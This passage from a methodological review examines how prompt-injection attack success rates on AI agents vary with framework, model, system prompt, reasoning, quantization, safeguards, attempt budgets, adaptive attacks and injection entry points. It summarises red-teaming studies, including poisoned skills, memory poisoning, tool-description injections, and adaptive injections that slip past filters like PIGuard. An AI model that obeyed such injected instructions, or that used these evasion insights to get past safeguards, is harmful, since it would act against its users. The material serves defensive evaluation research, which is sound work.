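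*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found a larger framework effect. The researchers tested OpenClaw and five commercial products built on it with 205 attacks covering the stages of a break-in, from looking around the system to stealing data. With Kimi-K2.5 as the underlying model, 50 attacks (24%) succeeded on OpenClaw and 84 (41%) on KimiClaw, a cloud service from Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI. A gap that size would rarely arise by chance (p < 0.001).

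Wang and colleagues emphasize the results for individual stages, where the differences are larger but there is much less evidence for them. Lateral movement, spreading from one computer to others on the network, succeeded 1 time out of 12 (8.33%) on OpenClaw and 8 times out of 12 (66.67%) on KimiClaw.

| Attack stage | OpenClaw with Kimi-K2.5 | KimiClaw with Kimi-K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral movement | 1 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
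| Execution of malicious code | 0 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Resource development | 2 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Credential access | 4 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Data exfiltration | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| All 13 stages | 50 of 205 | 84 of 205 |

The 95% intervals for lateral movement run from 1% to 35% on OpenClaw and from 39% to 86% on KimiClaw. Taken alone, the difference is significant (p = 0.009), but it is the largest of 13 differences, and correcting for that raises the p-value to about 0.12. KimiClaw is probably more exposed to this kind of attack, but 24 runs are too few to establish that it is eight times as exposed.

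OpenClaw did slightly worse than KimiClaw against attacks that try to steal credentials or send data out. One possible reason is that KimiClaw's web interface has a keyword filter, which rejects messages containing sensitive terms such as the path of a system password file. The filter can stop an attack before it reaches the model or the agent software.

Wang and colleagues attribute KimiClaw's higher overall rate to deeper tool use and more permissive controls. But they also describe KimiClaw as passing requests from a web page to an OpenClaw gateway, which manages the session and runs the tools, so the two systems share most of their components. The difference in rates could come from permissions or from the host computer. For example, an agent can log in to neighboring servers only if it can reach some.

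Their summary table is also easy to misread. It compares six products by name, but the OpenClaw column comes from a run with GPT-5.4 mini. Compared with that column's overall rate of 19.4%, KimiClaw looks 21 points worse, but the gap is about 17 when both products use the same model. The product with the highest overall rate, Tencent's QClaw at 54.9%, ran on Claude Sonnet 4, so its rank is ambiguous in the same way as Google ADK's.

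### Why the two effects cannot simply be added

The SecLaw comparison showed that a framework's benefit for one model may not carry over to another. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) provides enough data to measure this mismatch.

Their 155 cases each give a coding agent an ordinary task along with poisoned skills and supporting files. A script written for each case then checks whether the agent took the unsafe action. They ran two models, GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M2.7, in both Codex (here OpenAI's command-line coding agent, not a model) and Claude Code, Anthropic's counterpart.

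| Underlying model | Codex | Claude Code | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 50.3% (78 cases) | 33.5% (52 cases) | −16.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 33.5% (52 cases) | 34.2% (53 cases) | +0.6 |

GLM-5.1's rate was 16.8 points lower in Claude Code than in Codex. A tester who assumed the same drop for MiniMax, whose rate in Codex was 33.5%, would predict about 17% in Claude Code. The actual rate was 34.2%, about twice the prediction. The framework also changes how the models compare. MiniMax looks much safer than GLM-5.1 in Codex, but the two look about equally safe in Claude Code.

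Statisticians call this an interaction. Adding it to the earlier model means giving each pairing of model $M$ and framework $F$ a term of its own:

$$r(M,F) = \mu + \alpha_M + \beta_F + \gamma_{MF}$$

If every $\gamma_{MF}$ is zero, the effects add up. To check, one subtracts the framework's effect on one model from its effect on the other:

$$\big[r(\text{GLM}, \text{Codex}) - r(\text{GLM}, \text{Claude Code})\big] - \big[r(\text{MiniMax}, \text{Codex}) - r(\text{MiniMax}, \text{Claude Code})\big]$$

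$$= \frac{78-52}{155} - \frac{52-53}{155} = \frac{27}{155} \approx 17 \text{ points}$$

Comparing how much a framework change affects two models requires results for both models in the same two frameworks. The grid from Chen and colleagues doesn't have all four results for any such combination, so we can't tell from it whether OpenClaw would help GPT-5.4 as much as it helped GPT-5.2.

Some interactions appear only because results are measured in percentages, since the same change in the odds is fewer percentage points near 0% or 100%. That doesn't explain the difference between GLM-5.1 and MiniMax, because Codex doubled the odds for GLM-5.1 and left MiniMax's almost unchanged. The p-value for this difference is about 0.03, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence of an interaction.

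MiniMax may have been too weak to expose Codex's flaws. It completed only 17.4% of its tasks in Codex, compared with 36.1% for GLM-5.1, and an agent that fails at ordinary steps may also fail at the attacker's. Its totals were nearly equal partly because differences between types of attack cancelled out. In Codex, attacks that leave lasting changes succeeded more often (57.7% against 38.5%), while attacks that exceed the agent's authority succeeded less often (32.0% against 48.0%), with about 25 cases in each group.

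Jin and colleagues examined the records of successful attacks to find their causes. Codex more often went wrong early, by accepting a poisoned instruction as part of the job, whereas Claude Code tended to go wrong later, while carrying out the work. If that pattern is general, a defense that examines instructions would suit Codex better than Claude Code. Their defense experiment doesn't test this, because they tried written safety policies only on Codex and tool-blocking rules only on Claude Code. The policies reduced successful attacks, though Codex also completed fewer tasks, and the blocking rules did not reduce successful attacks. Framework and defense are therefore confounded in these results, as framework and model were for Google ADK.

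### Does the model or the framework matter more?

The four studies allow a rough comparison. In the table, the framework column shows how far the rate moved for one model across frameworks, and the model column shows the gap between the safest and the least safe model on one framework. Odds ratios are in brackets.

| Study | Same model, different framework | Same framework, different model |
|---|---|---|
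| Chen and colleagues, indirect | 11.1 points (1.6) | 24.0 points (3.3) |
| Chen and colleagues, direct | 20.2 points (2.3) | 30.7 points (3.6) |
| Wei and colleagues | 8.6 points (1.4) | 35.0 points (4.5) |
| Wang and colleagues | 16.6 points (2.2) | 4.9 points (1.3) |
| Jin and colleagues | 0.6 points (1.0) and 16.8 points (2.0) | 16.8 points (2.0) and 18.7 points (2.8) |

Changing the framework at most roughly doubled the odds of a successful attack. Changing the model usually had a larger effect, but the comparison is biased toward that result because several of the model ranges cover three to five models, while most of the framework figures compare only two frameworks. The framework mattered more only in the study by Wang and colleagues, which compared just two models on OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi-K2.5. A reader who knows the model but not the framework could easily be off by a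 factor of two in the odds. That error is smaller than the one an unknown model can cause, but it is still large enough to reverse many rankings.

### A larger experiment, without attackers

The best-controlled evidence on interaction comes from *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), which did not involve prompt injection. Gringras put the same questions to six models in four ways and analyzed 60,112 answers. The questions tested for social bias, false beliefs, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Gringras registered the hypotheses and the main analysis in advance, which is rare in this field.

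In the baseline condition, the model received the question directly. The other three conditions used simple frameworks:

- a ReAct loop, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools such as a calculator
- a second copy of the model that criticizes the first answer and lets the model revise it
- "map-reduce", in which the model splits the question into parts, answers each part separately and combines the results

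The share of safe answers was 75.9% in the baseline, 75.1% with the ReAct loop and 75.0% with the critic. Both differences are within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for differences too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered the share to 68.6%, a loss of 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1).

Much of that loss came from the way map-reduce altered the test. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and splitting them into separate calls usually removed the answer options. Gringras restored the options for 200 questions, which recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models but none for Llama 4. A framework can therefore change a score by changing what the model is asked, even if the model's tendencies stay the same. A security test would have the same problem if the framework cut off a long email before the line with the attack.

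Averaging across models also hides opposite effects. With map-reduce, the share of non-sycophantic answers fell by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 (from 49.0% to 32.2%) and rose by 18.8 points for Llama 4 (from 11.0% to 29.8%). The average change across the five models tested on sycophancy was 0.4 points, so someone who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that the framework made no difference to these two models. Changing the measurement scale cannot remove this interaction between model and framework, because the effects have opposite signs.

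Gringras also calculates that the choice of framework explains only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. The small share is compatible with large changes for particular models, because opposite shifts cancel in an average effect. These frameworks were also much simpler than OpenClaw or Claude Code. They had no email to read or files to delete, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often an attack on a real agent would succeed.

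A design's name can be too vague to predict its effect. In a small follow-up on 50 bias questions with one DeepSeek model, Gringras compared two versions of map-reduce. The version built for the study lowered accuracy by 28 points, while one built with LangChain, a popular toolkit for agents, lowered it by 4. In the LangChain version, each call still included the original question.

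## Which settings behind the model's name change the result?

A model's name can be as vague as a framework's. "Claude Opus 5" doesn't specify which instructions the model received, how much it reasoned before acting or which filters were in place. For an open model, the name also omits the numerical precision and the serving software. Some of these settings can change an attack success rate as much as switching models does, but there is little evidence on whether the others matter.

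### Snapshot, quantization and serving software

Developers often update a model without renaming it, and each dated, fixed version is called a snapshot. People who run an open model on their own hardware also choose which software serves it and how far to quantize it, which means storing its weights at lower precision to save memory.

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) measured the effect of these choices with a secret-keeping game. The model's system prompt contains a secret key and an instruction to keep it confidential, and an attack succeeds if the key appears in the reply. The study ran 1,000 attacks of 16 types, including prompt injections and jailbreaks, against each version of a model. It drew the system prompt from a pool of 1,000 variants so that the result did not depend on a single wording.

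The November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked the key in 4.63% of attacks, and the newer January 2024 snapshot was weaker, leaking it in 16.11%. That gap is far too large to be due to chance. Snapshots under other model names differed much less. Two snapshots of GPT-4 had rates of 9.56% and 8.05%, and three of GPT-4 Turbo ranged from 1.81% to 2.31%. Chance could explain these differences. GPT-4o's rate fell from 1.01% to 0.10% between two snapshots, but this tenfold drop reflects only about ten leaks versus one.

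Evertz and colleagues compared versions of open models from Ollama (a program for running models locally) and TheBloke (a publisher of converted model files). The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Model and source | 2-bit | 3-bit | 4-bit | 8-bit | Unquantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7b, Ollama | 69.52 | 40.95 | 15.49 | 14.29 | 18.21 |
| CodeLlama 7b, TheBloke | 67.35 | 70.41 | 58.16 | 63.27 | 19.39 |
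| Llama 2 7b, Ollama | 1.61 | 8.05 | 4.02 | 5.73 | 6.14 |
| Llama 2 7b, TheBloke | 13.88 | 17.35 | 29.59 | 6.64 | 11.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8b, Ollama | 32.33 | 22.59 | 16.87 | 10.04 | 21.18 |

The rate for the Ollama version of CodeLlama stays fairly flat down to 4 bits and then climbs steeply, as one would expect if lost precision were the cause. Lost precision doesn't explain the rate for TheBloke's version, which triples between full precision and 8 bits, where the model loses little precision, and then barely moves. Something else probably changed along with the precision, perhaps the template that marks where the system prompt ends. The rate for "CodeLlama 7b at 4 bits" could be 15% or 58%, depending on the version.

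Llama 2 had its lowest rate at 2 bits on Ollama, but this may not mean it was more secure. A badly degraded model might be unable to repeat the key at all, and the game would count that as a successful defense.

These are old chat models without tools, so the percentages are weak evidence of the rates for current agents. But anyone who runs an agent on an open model still has to choose a precision and a server.

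### The system prompt

The system prompt affects how readily an agent acts, and therefore how often attacks can succeed. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, found an attack success rate of zero for Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo under the default system prompt. In the records, the agent often put off financial actions when the details were incomplete, so the researchers told Haiku in its prompt that it had enough information to act and should not ask for clarification.

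With the new prompt, at least one of seven fixed attack templates worked on 1.5% of 130 pairs of user task and attacker goal. On the banking tasks, Zhang and colleagues also pooled attacks from a trained attacker, an automated search and seven human experts, and at least one of these worked on 97.6% of pairs. These attacks were much stronger, so it is unknown how much the new prompt contributed to that figure. But the original zero was clearly poor evidence that Haiku could recognize an injection.

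Both prompts reflect realistic uses. An agent that asks before paying is safer if someone is there to answer, and an owner who tells it to work through the night without asking questions gives up that protection. Zhang and colleagues describe the change only for Haiku, so Haiku's results are not strictly comparable with those of the other nine models they tested.

Prompts that warn the model about attacks also vary widely in effect. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tests attacks that plant false entries in an agent's long-term memory. On one model, the attack worked 96.8% of the time with a naive warning in the prompt, but never worked with a warning produced by GEPA, a method that improves prompts automatically. The GEPA warning was less reliable against an attacker who adapted to the defense, and on one model the attack still worked 64.6% of the time. Readers therefore need the text of the prompt,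 because "we hardened the system prompt" doesn't adequately describe a test.

Reports also need to give the system prompt's date. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic publishes the current and past system prompts of its consumer apps, and that Haiku 4.5 has had two, dated October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic does not publish the prompts for Claude Code or Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, where an injection could do more damage.

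### Reasoning effort and temperature

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a setting controls whether they do so and how much they write. According to *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026), an agent that reasons decides whether to follow an injection during its reasoning, not at the moment it reads the injection. Longer reasoning could therefore help the model spot the attack, but it could also lead the model to justify complying.

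Results for Claude Opus 4.8 are mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, the model's successor, reports the following rates for Opus 4.8 without added safeguards. The numbers in brackets are scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded.

| Test | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 17.44% (38 of 40) |
| Controlling a computer's screen | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 6.21% (9 of 14) |
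| Browsing | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 17.8% (60 of 129) |

Reasoning more than halved the attack success rate in coding and nearly doubled it in browsing. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance, even counting by scenario (p < 0.001 for coding and about 0.01 for browsing). The cause of the reversal is unclear because the tests also used different attackers. Coding and screen control faced an automated attacker with 200 attempts per scenario, while browsing faced attacks by professional red-teamers with 10. A reader who knows only that reasoning was on therefore can't tell whether it raised or lowered the rate.

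The same document reports nearly equal rates for Opus 5 in coding with reasoning (0.56%) and without it (0.41%), but the comparison is invalid because both sets of runs used reasoning. Anthropic explains in its later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that Gray Swan had found an error in its own tests, which affected the runs labeled "without thinking" for the Claude 5 models. The interface's default had changed, so leaving the setting blank now switched reasoning on. The testers did not know this, and only an explicit value in each request would have prevented the mistake.

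*Climbing the Hill* varies the amount of reasoning in only one model, GPT-5.6 Terra, where the amount mattered less than whether the model reasoned at all. The study ran the same trained attacker against the model at low, medium and high reasoning effort on GitHub, shopping and everyday tasks. The attacker's first attempt succeeded 19.4% of the time at low effort, 18.3% at medium and 17.6% at high. On the GitHub tasks alone, however, the success rate was highest at high effort, at 31.4%.

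Temperature, the randomness setting, should matter too. Suppose the model's response to an attack came down to a single choice between obeying and ignoring it, and the probability of obeying were $p$ at temperature 1. At temperature $T$, the odds of obeying would be

$$\frac{p_T}{1-p_T} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/T}$$

An attack that works 10% of the time at temperature 1 would work about 1% of the time at 0.5, while one that works 60% of the time would rise to 69%. At temperatures near zero, the first would almost never work and the second almost always would. Lowering the temperature could therefore raise or lower the average success rate, depending on the mix of attacks. Retrying a failed attack word for word would also become less useful.

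A real agent makes thousands of such choices in a run, so the formula only illustrates the mechanism. The size of the effect in agents is uncertain, and readers can't estimate it if the tester doesn't report the temperature.

### Context length and tools

A model's instructions, tool results and reasoning must all fit within a limit on how much text it can process at once. When a run reaches the limit, the framework has to drop some text or stop. Dropping text can remove the attack, but it could also remove an instruction to distrust outside content and so raise the attack success rate. A run that stops early may complete neither the user's task nor the attacker's.

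This setting can easily differ between the models being compared, as it did in *SecOPD*. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3.6-27B to resist injections and compared their training method with others on 949 AgentDojo pairs. The attack success rate was 26.7% for the original model, 5.5% for a version trained with the earlier Meta-SecAlign method and 4.7% for their own. But their version ran with a maximum context of 32,768 tokens (word fragments), while the other two ran with 16,384.

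The mismatch probably can't account for the drop from 26.7% to 4.7%. It matters more for the gap between 5.5% and 4.7%, which amounts to about seven pairs and could be chance anyway (p ≈ 0.5). To measure the effect of context length itself, Peng and colleagues would have to run one version of the model at both limits.

Two other settings complicate the paper's results. All the AgentDojo runs used an option that repeats the user's request as a defense against injections, so even the model labeled "undefended" had some protection. Those runs also had reasoning switched on, whereas it was off for the paper's main result, a 9.0% success rate against a stronger, adaptive attack on text tasks.

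The choice of tools limits what an attack can achieve. If the agent has no payment tool, an attack that needs one will fail whatever the model does.

Most of the measured evidence on how tool sets affect results is indirect. Without safeguards, Claude Mythos 5 had a rate of 0.45% in Anthropic's coding test and 29.7% in its browsing test. The scenarios and attackers also differed between the tests, so the gap can't be attributed to the tools alone.

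The format of tool results has a clearer effect. Zhang and colleagues converted every tool result on AgentDojo from text to an image before the model read it. The attack success rate fell from 83.1% to 41.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 29.2% to 7.7% for GPT-5.4 mini. They explain that training teaches models to obey written instructions but to treat images mainly as something to describe. With images, some models completed fewer user tasks under attack. GPT-5.4 mini fell from 71.4% to 64.9%, although Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 77.7% to 87.4%. A report on a browser agent should therefore mention whether the agent read pages as text or as screenshots.

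### Permission mode and safeguards

An agent's permission mode determines which actions it can take without a human's approval and, in some products, which safeguards run. In Anthropic's "auto mode", an attack has to get past probes that scan tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them, and also past a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

Anthropic tested the combination on 129 browsing scenarios in Claude Cowork, with ten attempts at each. These are the rates with reasoning switched on:

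| Underlying model | No safeguards | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% |

Without safeguards, the choice of model changes the success rate more than thirtyfold. With auto mode, the four models are indistinguishable, because the 0.08% for Opus 4.8 is a single success in 1,290 attempts. Even with zero successes in 129 scenarios, the true rate could be as high as about 2.3% of similar scenarios (3 divided by 129).

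The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, credits the model, but according to the article, the zero attack success rate depends on auto mode. Auto mode had already reduced the rate to almost zero for the older Opus 4.8, so the safeguards account for most of the result.

Many Cowork users have neither of the two configurations in the table. Cowork always runs the probes, even outside auto mode, so "no safeguards" is a test setup. Anthropic doesn't report a browsing rate for the probes alone, or how often auto mode blocked legitimate actions in this test.

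Probes alone were much less effective in the other two tests. With reasoning on, they cut the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 by 70% in coding (from 7.03% to 2.09%) but by only 28% in screen control (from 7.14% to 5.11%). The older Opus 4.6 was also hard to protect in screen control. VentureBeat reports that an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them, though no attacks on the same model succeeded in a coding test.

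The version of a safeguard also matters. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic measured each model without safeguards, with its browser extension's original safeguards, and with improved safeguards. For Opus 4.5, the rates were 8.0%, 7.6% and 1.4%, respectively. "Safeguards on" could therefore mean a reduction of 5% or of more than 80%. Defaults also change over time. Auto mode had become the default permission mode in Claude Code by the time of the Fable 5.1 card, so "default settings" no longer describes the same system.

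### When a different model answers

Some safeguards change which model answers a request. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1 as possibly involving hacking or biological weapons, Anthropic's system can pass it to the older Opus 4.8. Tests for the Fable 5.1 card included this fallback for the first time.

In the coding test, Fable 5.1 had an attack success rate of 9.26% without the probes, far above the 0.56% that Anthropic had published for Opus 5 only one card earlier. But Opus 4.8 had answered 95% of the valid requests. If a share $w$ of requests goes to the fallback model, the measured rate is

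$$r = w\,r_{\text{fallback}} + (1-w)\,r_{\text{own}}$$

Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. With $w = 0.95$, the formula gives 9.3%, so the published rate for Fable 5.1 in coding almost entirely reflects Opus 4.8. Fable's own rate may be very low, but the 369 requests are not a fair sample, because they are the ones the classifier let through. Attacks that look less like hacking may also be less effective.

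The fallback also affects Opus 5, whose rate in the coding test rose from 0.56% in its own system card to 2.68% in the later one. Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the valid requests in the later test. If Opus 5's own rate had stayed at 0.56%, a rate of about 4.3% on those requests would produce the 2.68%. Opus 4.8 had a rate of 7.03% in the earlier test, so the fallback could account for the whole rise.

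In this case, a classifier meant to stop misuse by the user made injection attacks more likely to succeed, because it sent requests to a less resistant model. Falling back to another model doesn't always raise the risk. On Gray Swan's benchmark, which covers tool use and screen control as well as coding, 23% of the Fable 5.1 runs fell back to an older model, and the attack success rate was about 0.07% whichever model answered.

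A product name can also indicate a set of safeguards. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards. A tester who names one of them discloses something about the safeguards only to readers who know the convention.

### Bare models against public endpoints

Comparisons between developers are harder to control, because outsiders usually can't switch off a company's safeguards. The Opus 5 card compares Claude with other companies' models on 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks from Gray Swan's benchmark. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, and 16.5% against Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards, while the others ran on the public endpoints that paying customers use, which "may or may not include additional safeguards".

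The model and an unknown part of the configuration therefore both differ. If the other companies' endpoints filter out some attacks, their models are weaker than they appear, and Anthropic's lead is larger. The mismatch is thus unlikely to have created an eightfold gap in Anthropic's favor. However, an endpoint might also pass some requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic's own fallback does, which could make another company's model look weaker than it is. All the models used extended reasoning, but not necessarily the same amount.

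The later card's tests of Claude include the standard misuse classifiers and the fallback, but not the protections against injection, and the benchmark has grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The 15-attempt rate for Opus 5 rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. Both the attacks and the configuration changed, so the increase doesn't show that the model became weaker. Fable 5.1 had a rate of 1.0%, compared with 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company.

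Two cleaner comparisons are possible. Testing every model without safeguards would show which model resists injection best, but it requires each developer's cooperation. Anyone with an account at each company could instead test every public endpoint, which would show which service is safest to buy on the day of the test.

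## What must be known about the attack and the counting?

Two testers can run the same model with identical settings and still publish very different attack success rates. One might give the attacker a single try with text copied from an old benchmark, while the other allows a hundred tries with attacks tuned to the target. They might also count different outcomes as successes.

### How many attempts does the attacker get?

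An attacker who fails can usually try again, so many testers report the share of targets compromised within a fixed number of attempts, called the attempt budget. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for attacks it describes as "very strong". These attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Any of these could be the headline figure for the same model in the same test.

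A reader who knows only the first figure can't work out the others. If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.047$, this gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred, well above the measured 63%. The likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others. If target $i$ falls with probability $p_i$ on each attempt, the expected share of $N$ targets broken within $k$ attempts is

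$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

Attacks on easy targets succeed early, and further attempts on those targets do not raise the success rate. For a given average success rate on a single attempt, the success rate over any larger number of attempts is therefore lower when targets differ in difficulty than when they are equally difficult.

The table compares the measured rates with three simple models. In the "two groups" model, each attempt has a 7.5% chance of succeeding against 63% of targets and no chance against the rest. In the "smooth spread" model, each target's chance of being compromised per attempt is drawn from a Beta distribution, a standard curve for proportions, with parameters 0.37 and 7.5.

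| Attempts | Measured | Equal difficulty | Two groups | Smooth spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% | 63% |
| 1,000 | – | 100% | 63% | 84% |

The two-group model fits best, but three data points are weak evidence that 37% of the targets are unbreakable. Under the smooth spread, more than half of those targets would be broken within 1,000 attempts.

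Extrapolating to more attempts is risky because the result depends on the hardest targets, which a small test measures least accurately. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that the average failure rate follows a power law in the number of attempts only if the distribution of single-attempt success rates has a matching power-law shape near zero. Earlier work reported such a law for repeated jailbreak attempts, but *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that the success rate does not follow it cleanly.

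The equal-difficulty formula does apply to an attacker who tries a new random target each time. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) derives both this case and the case of repeated attempts on one target, for jailbreaks. Applying these results to Gray Swan's figures gives a 99% chance of breaking at least one target for someone who attacks a hundred random targets once each, and a 63% chance for someone who attacks one random target a hundred times. A report should specify whether its attack budget counts attempts on one target or across many.

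Temperature can also change the effect of repeated attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures and found that the average single-attempt success rate changed little except at the highest settings, but the success rates of individual prompts became much more varied. Two configurations with the same single-attempt rate could therefore have different success rates after a hundred attempts.

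### Static and adaptive attacks

An attacker gains the most from extra attempts when they can learn from each failure. A static attack is fixed in advance, while an adaptive attack is revised against the system under test.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a static attack with an adaptive one on three of AgentDojo's four environments. These three contain 389 pairs of user task and attacker goal. The static attack was the handwritten one that comes with AgentDojo. For the adaptive attack, a second language model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) received a ranked list of earlier injections and how often each had worked, generated possible reasons why some had failed, and wrote a new one. It repeated this six times for each attacker goal, without information about which defense the agent used.

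PIGuard, a classifier that removes suspicious sentences from tool results, stopped every static attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but adaptive attacks on the same agent succeeded 28.0% of the time. One successful injection looked like ordinary billing details and contained no sentence that read as a command, so PIGuard let it through. With DataFilter, another defense, the success rate rose from 12.6% for static attacks to 33.4% for adaptive ones.

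GPT-4o-mini is an old, weak model, so these percentages are poor estimates for current agents. The same pattern held on the much stronger DeepSeek-v4-Pro, where PIGuard stopped every static attack but 8.2% of adaptive attacks succeeded.

A low success rate for static attacks may also have little to do with the defense. Static attacks succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defense, so any defense tested on that model would have looked excellent against them.

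Attacks labeled "adaptive" vary widely in strength. Ma and colleagues gave four earlier adaptive methods the same budget of trial runs against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, and the best had a success rate of 18.1%, compared with 28.0% for AutoDojo. AutoDojo's rate rose from 26.0% with two rounds of revision to 30.8% with twelve. Telling the attacking model why its injections had failed lowered AutoDojo's rate to 23.4%, apparently because the model focused on evading the filter and wrote injections that were less persuasive to the agent.

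An adaptive attack's success rate isn't an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve. Against GPT-4o-mini without a defense, AutoDojo succeeded 52.4% of the time, while the published breakdown by task type implies a rate of about 59% for the static attack. Ma and colleagues required AutoDojo's final injection to differ from every attack it started with, so it couldn't reuse a starting attack that worked better.

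Attack success also depends on how much the user's request leaves open. Without a defense, static attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 43.3% of the time when the user specified the action and all its details, 63.9% when the agent had to look up a detail such as the amount of a bill, and 87.5% when the user left the choice of action to outside content, such as a to-do list on a web page. Only 24 of the 389 pairs were of the last kind, so an owner who delegates freely may face more risk than the benchmark's average suggests.

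CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* had already reported a gap between static and adaptive tests in January 2025. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AgentDojo. Red-teamers from CAISI and its British counterpart then developed new attacks on some of the user tasks and tried them on others, where the best succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the three environments they were not designed for.

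### Do model rankings survive a change of entry point?

Most prompt-injection tests place the attacker's text in a tool's results, such as the body of an email. An attacker who controls a tool can also place it in the tool's description, which the model reads before deciding whether to use the tool.

In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on AgentDojo with the same text in each place. The table shows five of them, with each model's rank among the 13 in brackets (1 is the most resistant).

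| Underlying model | Attack in tool result | Attack in tool description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% (1) | 29.4% (6) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% (2) | 74.6% (13) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.3% (5) | 4.7% (1) |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% (12) | 6.8% (3) |
| Mistral Large | 61.6% (13) | 53.6% (12) |

Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 (44.9%) swap order, which is close to the roughly half that would swap if the two rankings were unrelated. Sakib and colleagues give a 95% interval of 39.7% to 52.6% in the main text and a wider one, 33.3% to 57.7%, in the appendix, and both include 50%.

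Gemini 3 Flash accounts for 11 of the 35 swaps. Without it, 24 of the remaining 66 pairs (36%) change order, so a ranking based on tool results still carries some information about the other 12 models. But the ranking is most misleading about the models that look safest, which a buyer would be most likely to choose. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were the only models with rates below 10% for tool results, and both were far more vulnerable through tool descriptions. This may be because their developers trained them against the more familiar kind of attack.

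Averaged over all 13 models, attacks placed in tool results succeeded more often (37.5%) than those placed in descriptions (31.5%). The rates for individual models are rough because Sakib and colleagues used one template for the attack text and ran some combinations of model and environment only 25 times, but these limitations can't explain the largest differences.

How well a defense works can also depend on where the attack enters. Sakib and colleagues tested a common defense, repeating the user's request to the agent, with three models on banking tasks. The success rate fell from 18.1% to 10.4% for attacks in tool results but rose from 51.1% to 54.6% for attacks in tool descriptions.

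The two entry points require different levels of access. Anyone can send an email, but changing a tool's description requires control over a tool that the agent has installed. In *SoK*, a review of 197 works on multi-agent systems, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ask that a threat model state where the attacker starts, what the attacker controls and which security property is at stake. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) found many benchmarks that test user requests and tool responses but few that test messages between agents.

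### Attacks tuned on a substitute

Attackers often can't see how their target responds. *Learning to Inject* (2026) describes how they instead tune the attack text offline on a substitute model and then use it against the real target. Researchers do the same when testing on the real target would be too expensive. The resulting attack success rate depends on the target's weaknesses and on how well the attack transfers from the substitute.

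Attacks tuned on one model can fail completely on another. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that attacks tuned on smaller open models did not carry over to frontier models such as GPT-5. A tester who used only those attacks would find GPT-5 very secure but would not learn how it handles an attack made for it.

Small substitute models are sometimes good enough for developing attacks, though. *SEAL* (2026) tuned malicious tool descriptions on small Qwen and Llama models, and one of its two types of attack remained effective against GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5. Attacks tuned on Qwen also worked well on Llama models, but those tuned on Llama worked less well on Qwen. The Llama models were generally easier to attack, and the researchers suspect that attacks developed on a more resistant substitute generalize better.

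Tests of web agents show an asymmetry similar to the one between Opus 4.5 and Qwen in the attacks replayed from Gray Swan's competition. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports that when attackers could hijack GPT-5 on a task, they could also hijack other models on it 82.5% of the time on average. When they could hijack the less robust DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 39.1%.

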